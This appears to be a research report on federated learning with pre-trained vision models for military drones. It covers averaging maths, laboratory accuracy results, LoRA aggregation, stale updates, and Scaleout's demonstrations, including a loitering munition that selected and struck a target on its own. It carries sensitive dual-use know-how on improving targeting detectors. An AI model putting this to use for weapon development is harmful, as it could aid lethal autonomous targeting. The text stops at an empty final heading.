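# Federated learning with pre-trained models on board military unmanned systems: reliability, update control and poisoned updates

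## What does it mean to combine a pre-trained model with federated learning on board?

Federated learning trains one model across many machines without collecting their data in one place. Each machine trains its own copy on the data it holds and sends only the resulting change to a coordinating machine, which merges the changes into a new shared copy. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems is now adapting it for military drones.

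Each drone carries a network that a developer has already trained, typically to find and name objects in camera images. Federated learning is then a way to keep that network current as the fleet collects new data. Evidence for how the method works comes from laboratory experiments on civilian images and text, and almost all the evidence that anyone uses it on military vehicles comes from the companies that sell it.

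### Pre-training, backbone, head and adapter

An image neural network uses stored numbers called weights, often millions of them, to turn a grid of pixels into an answer. To train it, a computer runs labelled examples through the network, measures how wrong the answers are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training from random weights takes a great many labelled images. Pre-training does this once, on a large general dataset such as photographs of everyday objects, and the developer saves the resulting weights in a file called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning starts from the checkpoint and continues training on a smaller dataset that matches the job, such as a few thousand aerial pictures of armoured vehicles.

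A pre-trained model can be reused for a new task because most of what the network does carries over. The backbone, which is by far the larger part, turns an image into features, which are numerical summaries of edges, textures and shapes. The head, a small part at the end, turns those features into an answer, such as a truck and its position in the frame. Edges and textures matter as much for recognizing a truck in snow as a cat on a sofa, so a developer can often keep the backbone unchanged and train only a new head.

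Training an adapter is a middle option between training the head alone and training the whole model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the pre-trained weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin tables of weights to a large pre-trained table. If the large table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights, while two thin tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 hold 16,000 in total, or 1.6 per cent as many. In federated learning, training fewer weights makes each message smaller, because a client (a machine that trains locally) sends a change for every weight it trained.

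Small drones run small models. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, by the research institute GovAI, explains that a more capable model needs a heavier chip that uses more power. A drone that relies on remote computing instead depends on a link that an enemy can jam. The drone in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) ran YOLOv8 Nano, a compact object detector, on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power computer board.

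### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out as a repeating round:

1. The aggregator, the machine that combines the results, picks some of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data, usually passing over the data several times.
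3. Each client returns its result. What matters is the update, the difference between the weights it received and the weights it ended with.
4. The aggregator averages the updates, giving each client a say in proportion to the number of examples it trained on, and adds the average to the shared model.

In symbols, let $w_t$ be the shared weights at round $t$, $w^k_{t+1}$ the weights that client $k$ ends with, $n_k$ its number of examples, and $n$ the total over the clients taking part. Then

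$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(w^k_{t+1} - w_t\bigr)$$

McMahan and colleagues average the weights themselves, which comes to the same thing because the shares add up to one.

Take three ground stations and follow a single weight that starts at 0.50. The numbers are invented.

| Client | Images | Weight after local training | Update | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
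| A, desert | 600 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.6 | +0.06 |
| B, town | 300 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| C, snow | 100 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.1 | +0.04 |

The contributions sum to +0.07, so the new shared weight is 0.57, and every station receives it. A real round does this for every trained weight at once. Station C's images pulled the weight towards 0.90, but it moved less than a fifth of the way, and it rose even though Station B's images pulled it down. Data that differ in kind from client to client are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and a model averaged across them can work well in the desert but badly in snow. In their own tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and text, McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg coped with such differences and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a method in which clients report after every training step.

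Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can fail outright. The same researchers trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full dataset than either network alone. A pre-trained checkpoint provides common starting weights, but FedAvg already does this at the start of every round, so any further benefit from pre-training has to come from the quality of those weights.

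Federated learning suits phones better than drones in one respect, because someone who types a message supplies the right answer for next-word prediction by typing the next word. When a drone films a shape under a camouflage net, nothing confirms what the shape is, so somebody has to label the picture. McMahan and colleagues also excluded clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates from the scope of their work, but a military user has to expect both.

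### Where the training happens

Running a model means passing an image through fixed weights to get an answer. Retraining changes the weights, which requires labels, more memory, and a second pass backwards through the network to work out each change. Company material often blurs the two, because recognising targets without a radio link sounds like learning without one. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, separates them in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. He says small platforms typically run the model in flight, while controlled retraining happens on a ground node or a more capable computer. Learning on board exists in research, but he says uncontrolled retraining in mid-mission "creates serious assurance problems".

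In Scaleout's account of its Arctic test, the camera delivered 30 frames a second, one every 33 milliseconds, and the detection pipeline took about 30 milliseconds. This suggests the board had little time to spare for training in the air, though it does not rule out training on the same board, perhaps after landing.

People use "federated learning on drones" for at least three different arrangements.

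In ground training, the vehicle only runs the model. When it brings its footage back, a ground node selects the useful frames and trains on them. The ground nodes are the federated learning clients, and they exchange updates through an aggregator. Scaleout says its platform works this way, with each ground station training on the data its battalion has gathered and the merged model going back to all the stations. Hellander adds that software picks out uncertain detections and unfamiliar objects, a person labels them, and the node tests the retrained model before an operator approves it.

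In on-board training, the vehicle is the client. It trains on its own images and sends an update to an aggregator at a command post. In announcing its project for NATO, Scaleout (2024) described models that update directly on drones, operators' tablets and field command posts, and send only the updates to a central server. Oracle, which supplied portable servers for the project, describes one of them as a "combiner" that merges updates from scattered drones or vehicles and can send the result upwards.

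Peer training has no aggregator. Each vehicle trains, swaps weights with whichever neighbours it can reach, and averages the weights it receives with its own. *Decentralized Federated Averaging* (2021) is one study of this method. It appeals to military users because the failure of a single command post cannot stop the training, but it also means that nobody holds an authoritative copy of the model. Scaleout's drones share a database of detections with one another, recording what they saw, where, and how confident the model was, but this sharing does not change any drone's weights.

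The company's statements do not all describe the same arrangement. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026), a brochure, says that a drone that loses its signal mid-mission "continues learning" and merges its updates on reconnecting. That is on-board training, which is hard to reconcile with Hellander's interview. His answer is more specific and claims less for the product, which is some reason to prefer it. On the public evidence, ground training is the arrangement closest to being used.

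### Why armed forces want it

Secrecy is the best reason to use federated learning. Footage from operations shows where a unit was and what it was looking at, and much of it is classified. In Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, Hellander says that current workflows send sensor data to a central server, which creates security risks and is often impossible on a contested network. Federated learning lets two units, or two allies, improve a common model without sharing their footage. The protection is incomplete because an update carries traces of the data behind it, and an attacker can try to reconstruct images from them. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* reports that such reconstruction often fails in realistic settings with the kinds of vision model the company uses.

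The small size of model updates is a weaker reason for federated learning when the alternative is to send selected images rather than all the video. An hour of video at 5 megabits a second comes to about 2.25 gigabytes. The larger of the two digit-recognition networks in McMahan and colleagues' first experiments has 1,663,370 weights, so at four bytes each an update is about 6.7 megabytes, however many images the client trained on. But if software has already chosen 300 useful stills at 200 kilobytes each, they total 60 megabytes, about the same as nine rounds of updates. Where secrecy is no obstacle, sending the stills to a central team may be simpler.

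Fortune (2025) reported that Russian jammers in Ukraine have made drones veer off course or fall out of the sky. A drone that runs its model on board can keep recognising objects despite jamming, and would do so equally well if a central laboratory had done all the training. Federated learning helps keep the model up to date when links to the rear are poor, though the updates still have to be sent at some point.

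*Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers* reproduces Hellander's argument for updating models quickly as their surroundings change. He argues that a model trained in a desert will work badly in a town, and that a force able to issue several improved versions within a day or a single operation has a lasting advantage. It is less clear whether federated learning is the quickest way to produce those versions. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone war than any NATO member, appears to use a more centralised approach. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small on-board models that developers can retrain quickly. It says the military filters relevant data out of the defence ministry's larger collection and lets companies train on it inside a protected environment. Keeping the data in one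 place suits a country with one ministry in charge, but would be harder to arrange among thirty-two allies.

### What exists in October 2026

The most visible public project is FEDAIR, short for Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon. Scaleout, a spin-off from Uppsala University, ran it in the 2025 round of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for young technology companies. Scaleout received €100,000, training and access to test sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

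The accounts of FEDAIR's work come from its participants. Oracle calls the result "field proven" and reports that drones and ground units trained together, with local command posts acting as aggregators while cut off from central command. It doesn't give the number of drones or the accuracy before and after training, and it doesn't describe the links. Press accounts are vaguer about where the learning took place. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* describes devices at the front sharing selected updates with computers at platoon or company headquarters, where the retraining happens. That could mean training on the ground or on board, depending on what "update" means here.

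Scaleout's other military work is better documented, and it is easy to mistake for federated learning. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors leads ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a project to build a cheap loitering munition, which is a drone that searches an area until it finds something to attack. At a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026, a drone running Scaleout's software detected several targets, estimated their positions, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. A pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. Hellander says that the recognition software ran on the drone's own computer "without connectivity", and Tom's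 Hardware also reports that the mission needed no communication.

Scaleout's engineering account describes a test at Karlskoga, at −18 °C and in fog. Tom's Hardware treats this test and the BAE demonstration as separate events, but Hellander gives the same temperature for the demonstration, so they may be the same event. Scaleout reports position estimates within one to two metres of the target's true position, and stable pursuit when the detector briefly lost sight of the target. These are the developer's figures, but they are specific enough for someone else to check.

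In both accounts, the model's weights stay the same from takeoff to landing, so it learns nothing during the flight. In the engineering account, Scaleout mentions federated learning only as something its platform offers to ground stations. Yet on its home page, Scaleout says it enabled drones "to learn and operate" at that winter demonstration. There is good evidence that it enabled them to operate, but none that it enabled them to learn.

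Scaleout's most concrete claim about federated training in the field concerns its ground node product, which Scaleout says it has tested in live exercises with real drone feeds and federated training across several nodes. It has also run a test with the Swedish Air Force in which one of two ground nodes lost its link. Its largest trial, with 10,000 clients that connect only occasionally, was a simulation, according to the summary in Scaleout's *Research & Insights*.

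Fully combining a pre-trained model with later federated training is still mostly a plan. In June 2026 Scaleout announced a partnership with AI Verse, a French company that generates labelled artificial images of battlefields. The first model would be trained on these images before enough real footage exists, then improved through federated learning once units were using it. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* notes that nobody has independently verified the performance gains from AI Verse's images in Ukraine, and it gives no results for the two methods together.

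According to Tom's Hardware, no NATO procurement order or combat use had followed by September 2026. Scaleout says its platform is already in use under an "active licence", but that claim is about software on the ground, not an armed drone. DIANA has since opened a follow-on stage for companies moving towards operational use. NATO DIANA (2026) named the first five in May, all from the 2026 intake, so Scaleout was not among them.

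Comparable efforts elsewhere tend to have only half of the combination. *Northern lights*, from the software company Red Hat, reports a demonstration in which one operator sent updated models to an entire fleet with no outside network connection, but it does not mention the fleet training them. In May, IEEE AESS (2026), the aerospace and electronic systems society of the engineers' body IEEE, issued a call for solutions that lists federated learning able to withstand poisoned updates among its open challenges for aircraft electronics.

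## Does a pre-trained start make federated training more reliable?

In laboratory tests, starting federated training from a pre-trained model helps a good deal, especially when the clients' data differ most. Nearly all of these tests use everyday photographs, sketches or text, and the benefit can vanish when the clients' images look unlike the pre-training images. This is a concern for a fleet whose images are taken from above, often in infrared.

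### What the experiments found

Until 2022, most studies of federated learning started from random weights, and few researchers asked whether the starting weights mattered. Two groups then studied this independently. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues at Meta compared 15 variants of federated training on four image and text datasets in *Where to Begin?* (2022). Chen, Tu and colleagues trained each model both by FedAvg and centrally on the pooled data in *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning* (2023, first circulated in 2022). Comparing the two results shows how much accuracy is lost in federated training.

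To imitate non-IID data, researchers usually split a public dataset unevenly among clients, using a parameter α to set how uneven the split is. At α = 10 every client gets nearly the same mix of classes, while at α = 0.1 a typical client holds many pictures of a few classes and hardly any of the rest. In Chen and colleagues' main test, ten clients shared CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes, at α = 0.3. Starting from random weights, FedAvg reached 82.7% accuracy, against 91.7% for central training. Starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, the figures were 90.8% and 93.3%. Pre-training therefore narrowed the gap between federated and central training from 9.0 percentage points to 2.5.

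The same group also divided two datasets by location, which is closer to the situation of drones at different bases. One contains wildlife photographs from many locations, and the other street scenes from German cities, with one client per city. Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) later repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a different small network and a more uneven split in *Initialization Matters*.

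| Test | Federated, random start | Federated, pre-trained start | Central, random start | Central, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 (Chen and colleagues) | 82.7 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 (Jhunjhunwala and colleagues) | 63.6 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| Wildlife, 136 clients by location (Chen and colleagues) | 12.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 58.4 |
| Street scenes, 18 clients by city (Chen and colleagues) | 41.0 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 71.1 |

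The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the street scenes, where they measure how much the regions the model marks overlap the true ones.

In every row, pre-training raised federated accuracy by more than it raised central accuracy, but it did not close the gap between them, which was still nearly 13 points on the wildlife photographs. *TCT* (2022) also concluded that FedAvg gains greatly from a pre-trained start but still suffers from uneven data. *FedLWS* (2025) reports that FedAvg with a pre-trained network reached 91.30% on CIFAR-10 at α = 1 but only 86.74% at α = 0.1. Model size also seems to matter, since the larger pre-trained models in *FedYolo* (2023) withstood uneven data better than the smaller ones. Small drones have to use small models, so pre-training may protect them less than the headline results suggest.

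Nguyen and colleagues tested pre-training under conditions likely in a mixed fleet, where some machines compute faster than others. In each round, 30% of the clients made between one and five passes over their data while the rest made one. Methods designed to correct for this imbalance did better than plain local training when the model started from random weights, but they were no longer worth using when it started from pre-trained weights, provided that the aggregator used an adaptive rule, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The team also found that clients could train for longer between reports without lowering the final accuracy, which is useful if a vehicle can only report occasionally.

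### Why averaging works better

A pre-trained model can start with a higher error than random weights and still learn faster. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests where this happened, its initial error score was 2.71, against 1.90 for random weights. The direction of the clients' updates is a better clue to why pre-training helps. From random weights, the updates were almost at right angles to one another, so each client was changing the model in a way unrelated to the others. Averaging ten updates of equal length at right angles gives a step only about 32% as long as each of them, whereas ten identical updates keep their full length. From a pre-trained start, the updates were more alike, so averaging cancelled less of each one. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) found the same pattern in the features that ten clients'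 models produced after local training.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy instead. After local training, a client's model often did worse on the common test set than the shared model it had started from, with or without pre-training, because it had partly forgotten what it had learned from the other clients' data. Averaging the clients' models more than recovered the lost accuracy, and the gain was larger with a pre-trained start. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether pre-training reduces "client drift", but they measure it differently, so both results can hold. Clients' models can move in similar directions while each still loses accuracy on classes that it rarely sees. For a fleet, this suggests that a vehicle shouldn't fly with a locally trained model that hasn't been merged, because that model may be worse than the one it replaced.

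Jhunjhunwala and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Image networks contain filters, small pattern detectors that respond to something in the picture. They call a filter aligned if, before training starts, it already responds in the right direction to the pattern that identifies its class. In their simplified model, an aligned filter learns equally well however unevenly the clients' data are spread. For a misaligned filter, the guaranteed ratio of useful pattern learned to noise memorised is smaller by the factor

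$$h + \frac{1-h}{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of training steps a client takes between averagings, and $h$ measures how mixed each client's data are, from 0 when every client holds a single class to ½ when the two classes are evenly mixed. With 100 local steps, the factor is about 0.5 for evenly mixed data and 0.01 for clients with one class each. With a single local step, it is 1 in both cases. Uneven data therefore cause harm when clients train for a long time between contacts, and pre-training helps because it leaves fewer filters misaligned. In a deeper network on CIFAR-10, the estimated share of misaligned filters was 12.6% with pre-training and 25.5% without it.

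The proof covers a two-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes, so it explains the experiments but does not show how a real detector will behave. It also assumes that the useful patterns in the pre-training data are similar to those in the new task.

### Two worked pipelines

Most of these studies start federated training directly from a general checkpoint. A military developer would more likely adapt the model centrally first, as *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) does. This teaching exercise, written for a summer school in Paris in October 2026, starts with a small version of MobileNetV4, a network built for phones, pre-trained on ImageNet. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave it a new head for ten classes of doodle from the online game Quick, Draw! and trained the whole network centrally on 40,000 drawings. Accuracy on held-out drawings rose from 6.00%, worse than guessing,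 to 97.50%.

Ten simulated clients then trained the head alone, with the backbone frozen. The head turns 1,280 features into ten scores. It has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 weights, or 1.32%, so a client's update is 76 times smaller than an update to the full model. Because a frozen backbone always produces the same features from the same image, a client can compute the features once, store them, and train the head on them with no backward pass through the backbone. A modest on-board computer could probably do this.

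Sending only the head also saves bandwidth, which strengthens the case for federated learning. At four bytes a weight, one client uploads about 2.6 megabytes over 50 rounds, about as much as 13 still images of 200 kilobytes each.

The clean run, without any attacker, changed the model very little:

| Test data | Before federated training | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' training drawings (12,310) | 90.34% | 91.49% |
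| Clients' held-out drawings (1,365) | 89.67% | 89.89% |
| Global test set (5,000) | 97.66% | 97.64% |

More than half of the gain on the training drawings came in the first four rounds. The model got three more images right on the clients' held-out drawings and one fewer on the global test set. The researchers deliberately gave the clients drawings that the central model did poorly on, which helps explain why a new head over the same features helped so little with them.

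The stable global score is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Perifanis and Pavlidis disclose, 79.8% of the images in that test set were also in the data for central training. The set can still show whether federated training damaged what the model had already learned, but not how well the model handles new drawings. The clients' scores are pooled, so one client could have got worse while the total rose. All ten clients took part in every round, which no fleet under jamming could guarantee, and the drawings are white lines on a black background, which are very different from aerial video.

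For *Centrally Pretrained Federated Fine-Tuning*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Baxter (2020) built an off-grid network of Raspberry Pi computers as a step towards automated security at military bases. Clients trained only selected layers of a centrally pre-trained model. Baxter reports average reductions of 65.95% in processor load and 56.18% in electric current. With MobileNetV2, the clients also sent 81.59% fewer weights. These savings are large enough to matter on a small machine, but lower current doesn't guarantee that a battery lasts through more training, because the energy used also depends on how long the training takes.

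Baxter's MobileNetV2 model, which he tested on photographs of celebrities' faces, started at 90.75% accuracy and improved by 3.14% over 75 federated rounds. In both projects, the model owed nearly all of its accuracy to training done before the clients started. The benefit of federated learning would have to come when conditions change after the central training, such as when a unit moves from forest to desert. *Federated Art Chase* doesn't test that, because its clients received harder drawings of the same ten things.

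### When the pre-training images do not fit

Chen and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet barely helped on chest X-rays. FedAvg reached 68.9% from random weights and 69.1% from ImageNet weights. Weights pre-trained on fractals, which are computer-generated repeating shapes, gave 74.8%.

Thermal images could pose a similar problem. Brightness and colour in an ordinary photograph depend on reflected light, while a thermal camera records mostly the heat an object gives off. A truck can therefore look bright or dark depending on whether its engine has been running. A view from directly above also hides the wheels and windscreen that identify it as a truck in photographs taken from the ground. Pre-trained features for edges and simple shapes should still carry over, but the X-ray result is a good reason to measure how much they help rather than assume it.

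One remedy is to pre-train on artificial images that resemble the clients' own, which is the idea behind Scaleout's plan to use AI Verse's battlefield images. *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each client sends the server compressed summaries of its images, with noise added. The server uses them to generate pre-training images in a similar style. The paper reports that this cut total training time by over 52.5%, with accuracy comparable to competing methods. An armed force would have to decide whether summaries of classified footage are safe to send.

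Ma and colleagues support their approach with the X-ray experiment, which they describe as a success for "domain-relevant" synthetic images. But the synthetic images were fractals, which don't resemble X-rays. Chen and colleagues also used a different training method for the fractals, one that learns to match pairs of related images without human labels, so the method may account for some of the gain. Their result shows that ImageNet can be a poor start, but it doesn't show that imitation battlefield images would be better.

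A poor fit also limits what training the head alone can achieve. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only the last layer, it did nearly as well as full fine-tuning on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow, but much worse on CIFAR-10. If the backbone produces nearly the same features for a tank and a tractor, no head can separate them reliably. Perifanis and Pavlidis could freeze the backbone because they had already trained all of it on drawings. To keep updates small, a fleet probably also needs its whole backbone trained centrally first, on images from cameras like its own.

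A model with good average accuracy can still perform poorly for some clients. Chu, Han and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Starting Point* that existing pre-trained starting points often give limited accuracy on classes absent from pre-training, and accuracy that varies widely between clients. In military use, the model could perform poorly on a new type of enemy vehicle, or for the one unit stationed in the snow.

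### Forgetting and self-labelling

Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy on images like its new training data while lowering it on others, and the new data won't reveal the loss. Suppose a ground station retrains a whole detector on snow scenes. Training optimizes the detector for snow and does nothing to preserve its accuracy in the desert, so weights that were useful there can drift. Accuracy can also fall on images unlike either snow or desert scenes. As the backbone changes, the head adjusts to the new features of the snow scenes, but nothing in training ensures that it still works on the features of other images.

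Freezing the backbone limits this damage because the features stay fixed and forgetting can occur only in the head. Mixing some older images into each round of training also helps, if the client has the space and permission to store them.

*Federated Art Chase* reports a deterioration that hardly affected accuracy. The error score on the clients' held-out drawings fell from 0.4305 to 0.4089 by round 10, then rose to 0.4364, worse than at the start. Perifanis and Pavlidis think the model was growing more confident in a few wrong answers. That would be a problem for a system like Scaleout's, which picks out uncertain detections for a person to label, because the person would never see a confident mistake.

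The risk is greater if nobody labels the images. A developer who is short of labels may let the model label its own footage and then train it on the result. Suppose the footage shows 1,000 trucks and the detector misses 100 of them under camouflage nets. Detector training normally treats anything unlabelled as background, so the model learns to treat those 100 trucks as background. Keeping only the most confident detections makes this worse, because the trucks it was less sure of then count as background too. Averaging over many clients won't remove the error, since clients that started from the same model tend to miss the same trucks and so make the same wrong correction.

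Clients can use unlabelled images without guessing their labels. Chen and colleagues had clients train the network to recognise altered copies of the same picture before training it on labels. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.4% to 79.8% with random starting weights, but only from 87.9% to 88.0% with weights pre-trained on ImageNet. On that evidence, a fleet with a good pre-trained model still needs people to label pictures.

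### Averaging adapters

LoRA creates its own problem in federated training because it changes the model only through the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$. In the usual federated version, described by Ma and colleagues, clients send these matrices to the server, which combines them. If the server averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, the product of those averages generally differs from the average of the clients' products.

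The smallest example has two clients and one number in each table. Client 1 has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, so its change to the model is $1 \times 1 = 1$. Client 2 has $B = -1$ and $A = -1$, so its change is also 1. The correct average is therefore 1. But the two $B$ values average to 0, and so do the two $A$ values, so the server computes a change of $0 \times 0 = 0$ and loses everything the clients learned.

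For two clients with equal weight, the error is

$$\frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2}{2} - \frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)}{4}$$

Clients normally start each round with the same $B$ and $A$, so after a little training both differences on the right-hand side are small and their product is smaller still. Both differences grow when clients train locally for a long time on very different data, as vehicles that are often out of contact will. The error is zero if every client has the same $B$ or the same $A$.

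FFA-LoRA, one of the published remedies, uses this last fact. It fixes $A$ at the same random values on every client and trains only $B$, which roughly halves the message but leaves each client less freedom to adapt. FedEx-LoRA averages both tables separately, calculates the resulting error, and adds it to the large table of pre-trained weights, so every client must also receive that correction. FLoRA joins the clients' thin tables instead of averaging them, which gives an exact result that grows with the number of clients. With the 1,000-by-1,000 table from the earlier example, ten clients' adapters would hold 160,000 weights in total, or 16% of the full table instead of 1.6%. FlexLoRA multiplies out each client's pair, averages the full-size results, and compresses the average back into two thin tables, which can lose some detail.

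For a small detector, it may be simpler to avoid the problem by using a head like the one in *Federated Art Chase*, which is a single table that the server can average directly.

### Shared errors

Federated learning is meant to give every vehicle the benefit of what the others have seen. It also gives them the same mistakes. Suppose that three drones pass over an object and that each has a 5% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

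$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.000125$$

or 0.0125%, which is one object in 8,000. If all three run the same model and fail on the same objects, the chance is 5%, or one in 20. The second and third drones have then added nothing.

Real fleets will fall in between, because the drones look from different angles and at different moments. But even a small shared blind spot undoes most of the benefit. Suppose 2% of objects carry camouflage that the model never detects, and each drone misses 5% of objects in total, with its other misses independent of the other drones'. About 2.0% of objects then escape all three drones, 160 times the figure for fully independent errors. Almost all of these misses come from the blind spot, so a fourth drone with the same model would hardly help.

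The same reasoning applies to false alarms. When drones pool their detections, as Scaleout's do, three matching reports produced by the same model add little to the evidence from one, but an operator may take them as strong confirmation that a target is real.

Central training also has this problem if every vehicle receives the same model. Pre-training can spread it further, because two allies that never share an update may still have the same blind spots if both started from the same public checkpoint. A fleet could reduce the overlap by running a second model with a different backbone on some of its vehicles, or by giving some of them a different kind of sensor. Either choice adds a model to train and test and leaves fewer clients contributing to each one.

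## What happens to a shared model when vehicles lose contact?

A vehicle that loses its link can keep running its current model. Joint training becomes harder, because the aggregator needs rules for how long to wait for missing updates and how much weight to give late ones. In a fleet without an aggregator, the vehicles can end up with different models. Nearly all the measurements come from laboratory experiments on everyday images and text, and the most detailed public account of a cut link in a military test comes from the developer.

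### Late updates and how to discount them

Standard federated averaging is synchronous, so the aggregator waits for all the clients it picked before it averages their updates. Suppose ten vehicles each have a working link 80% of the time, independently. The chance that all ten are reachable at a given moment is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If the links work half the time, the chance is one in 1,024. The aggregator can set a deadline and average the updates that have arrived, but then the training done by a vehicle that reports even a minute late is wasted.

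In asynchronous training, the aggregator updates the shared model as soon as each result arrives, creating a new version each time. Clients don't have to wait for each other, but they work from different versions. Staleness is the number of versions the shared model has advanced since a client last received it. If a vehicle leaves with version 12 and reports back when the shared model has reached version 20, its result has a staleness of eight.

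FedAsync, the method in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization* (2019), mixes the returning client's weights $w_k$ into the shared weights $w$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-m)\,w + m\,w_k$$

The mixing weight $m$ sets how much one client can change the shared model. Suppose one of the model's weights is 0.50 when a vehicle loses contact. The vehicle trains it to 0.60 while eight other clients move the shared value to 0.90. With $m = 0.6$, the returning vehicle's update lowers the shared value to 0.72, reversing almost half of the other clients' change.

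FedAsync therefore shrinks $m$ as staleness $s$ grows. One option is to multiply it by

$$(1+s)^{-a}$$

With $a = 0.5$, this is $1/\sqrt{1+s}$, so a result eight versions old gets one third of the weight of a current one. In the example, $m$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the shared value drops only to 0.84. *FRAIN to Train* (2025) lists this formula alongside FedAsync's two alternatives, a constant that ignores staleness and a "hinge" that gives results full weight up to a staleness limit $b$ and then multiplies their weight by $1/(a(s-b)+1)$. The table uses the settings from FedAsync's language-model test, $a = 0.5$ for the polynomial and $a = 10$, $b = 2$ for the hinge.

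| Staleness | Constant | Polynomial | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

With these settings, the hinge function practically discards updates more than two versions old. That would suit a data centre with a few slow machines better than a fleet under jamming.

In the FedAsync experiments, training with low staleness needed less computation than FedAvg to reach the same result. Higher staleness slowed training, in the worst case to about FedAvg's pace, and a large constant mixing weight could make it unstable. *Asynchronous Federated Optimization* calls the effect of staleness on a CIFAR-10 network "not catastrophic", but staleness in the language-model test never exceeded 16. If twenty ground nodes each report every ten minutes, the shared model advances 120 versions in an hour. If another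 node is jammed for that hour, its update receives one eleventh of the weight of a current one when it returns.

Staleness counts model versions, not elapsed time, so it can also understate how outdated a client's model is. If jamming cuts off communication across the whole fleet for a week, no new versions appear and every client returns with a staleness of zero, no matter how much the battlefield has changed.

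### Buffers, and who gets heard

A buffer slows the version count because the aggregator collects a set number of updates and averages them before issuing a new version. *FedStaleWeight* (2024) reports that if the greatest staleness without a buffer is $\tau$, a buffer of $b$ updates reduces it to at most $\tau/b$, rounded up. With a buffer of ten, the node that missed 120 versions would miss 12, and its discount factor would rise from one eleventh to a little over a quarter. Buffering also lets the aggregator compare several updates, which many defences against poisoned updates require. When few links are working, however, the buffer fills slowly and the updates in it age.

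Neither method corrects for differences in how often nodes report. Two ground nodes with equal amounts of data would have equal weight under FedAvg. If one reports ten times a day and the other once, the second supplies only one update in eleven, or 9%, under asynchronous training. Its update is also ten versions old when it arrives, so the polynomial discount cuts the update's weight to 0.30 and the node's share of the total weight to about 3%.

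Participation bias occurs when a shared model learns more from the vehicles that connect most often. In a military fleet, this probably favors less useful data, because jamming tends to be worst near the enemy and the units with the most useful new footage may therefore connect least.

Some systems deliberately add to the bias to train faster. *Pisces* (2022) describes a system that selects clients by their expected usefulness and gives lower priority to those likely to return stale updates. Since the aggregator can't know how stale an update will be before it arrives, it estimates staleness from the client's record. This was reasonable in the Pisces experiments, where each client's staleness stayed within a range of six versions on one dataset and three on another, but staleness caused by jamming isn't that regular.

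*FedStaleWeight* instead gives stale updates more weight, so that slow clients influence the model fairly. Its proof that training converges assumes a fixed upper limit on staleness, which no one can guarantee for a vehicle under jamming. Giving old updates more weight also brings back the problem in the worked example, where one late result undid other clients' progress. How much weight a late update should get depends on why it was late. An update from a slow computer in an ordinary place adds little, while a drone that spent two days over unfamiliar ground may have the only pictures of it. A rule based on staleness alone can't distinguish these cases, so a fleet would do well to measure accuracy separately for each unit, whichever rule it uses.

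Scaleout's simulation of 10,000 clients with intermittent connections is only slightly relevant here. In its *Research & Insights* summary, Scaleout claims "stable model convergence", which means that training settled down, but the model could still have worked poorly for the clients that rarely connected.

### The Swedish Air Force demonstration

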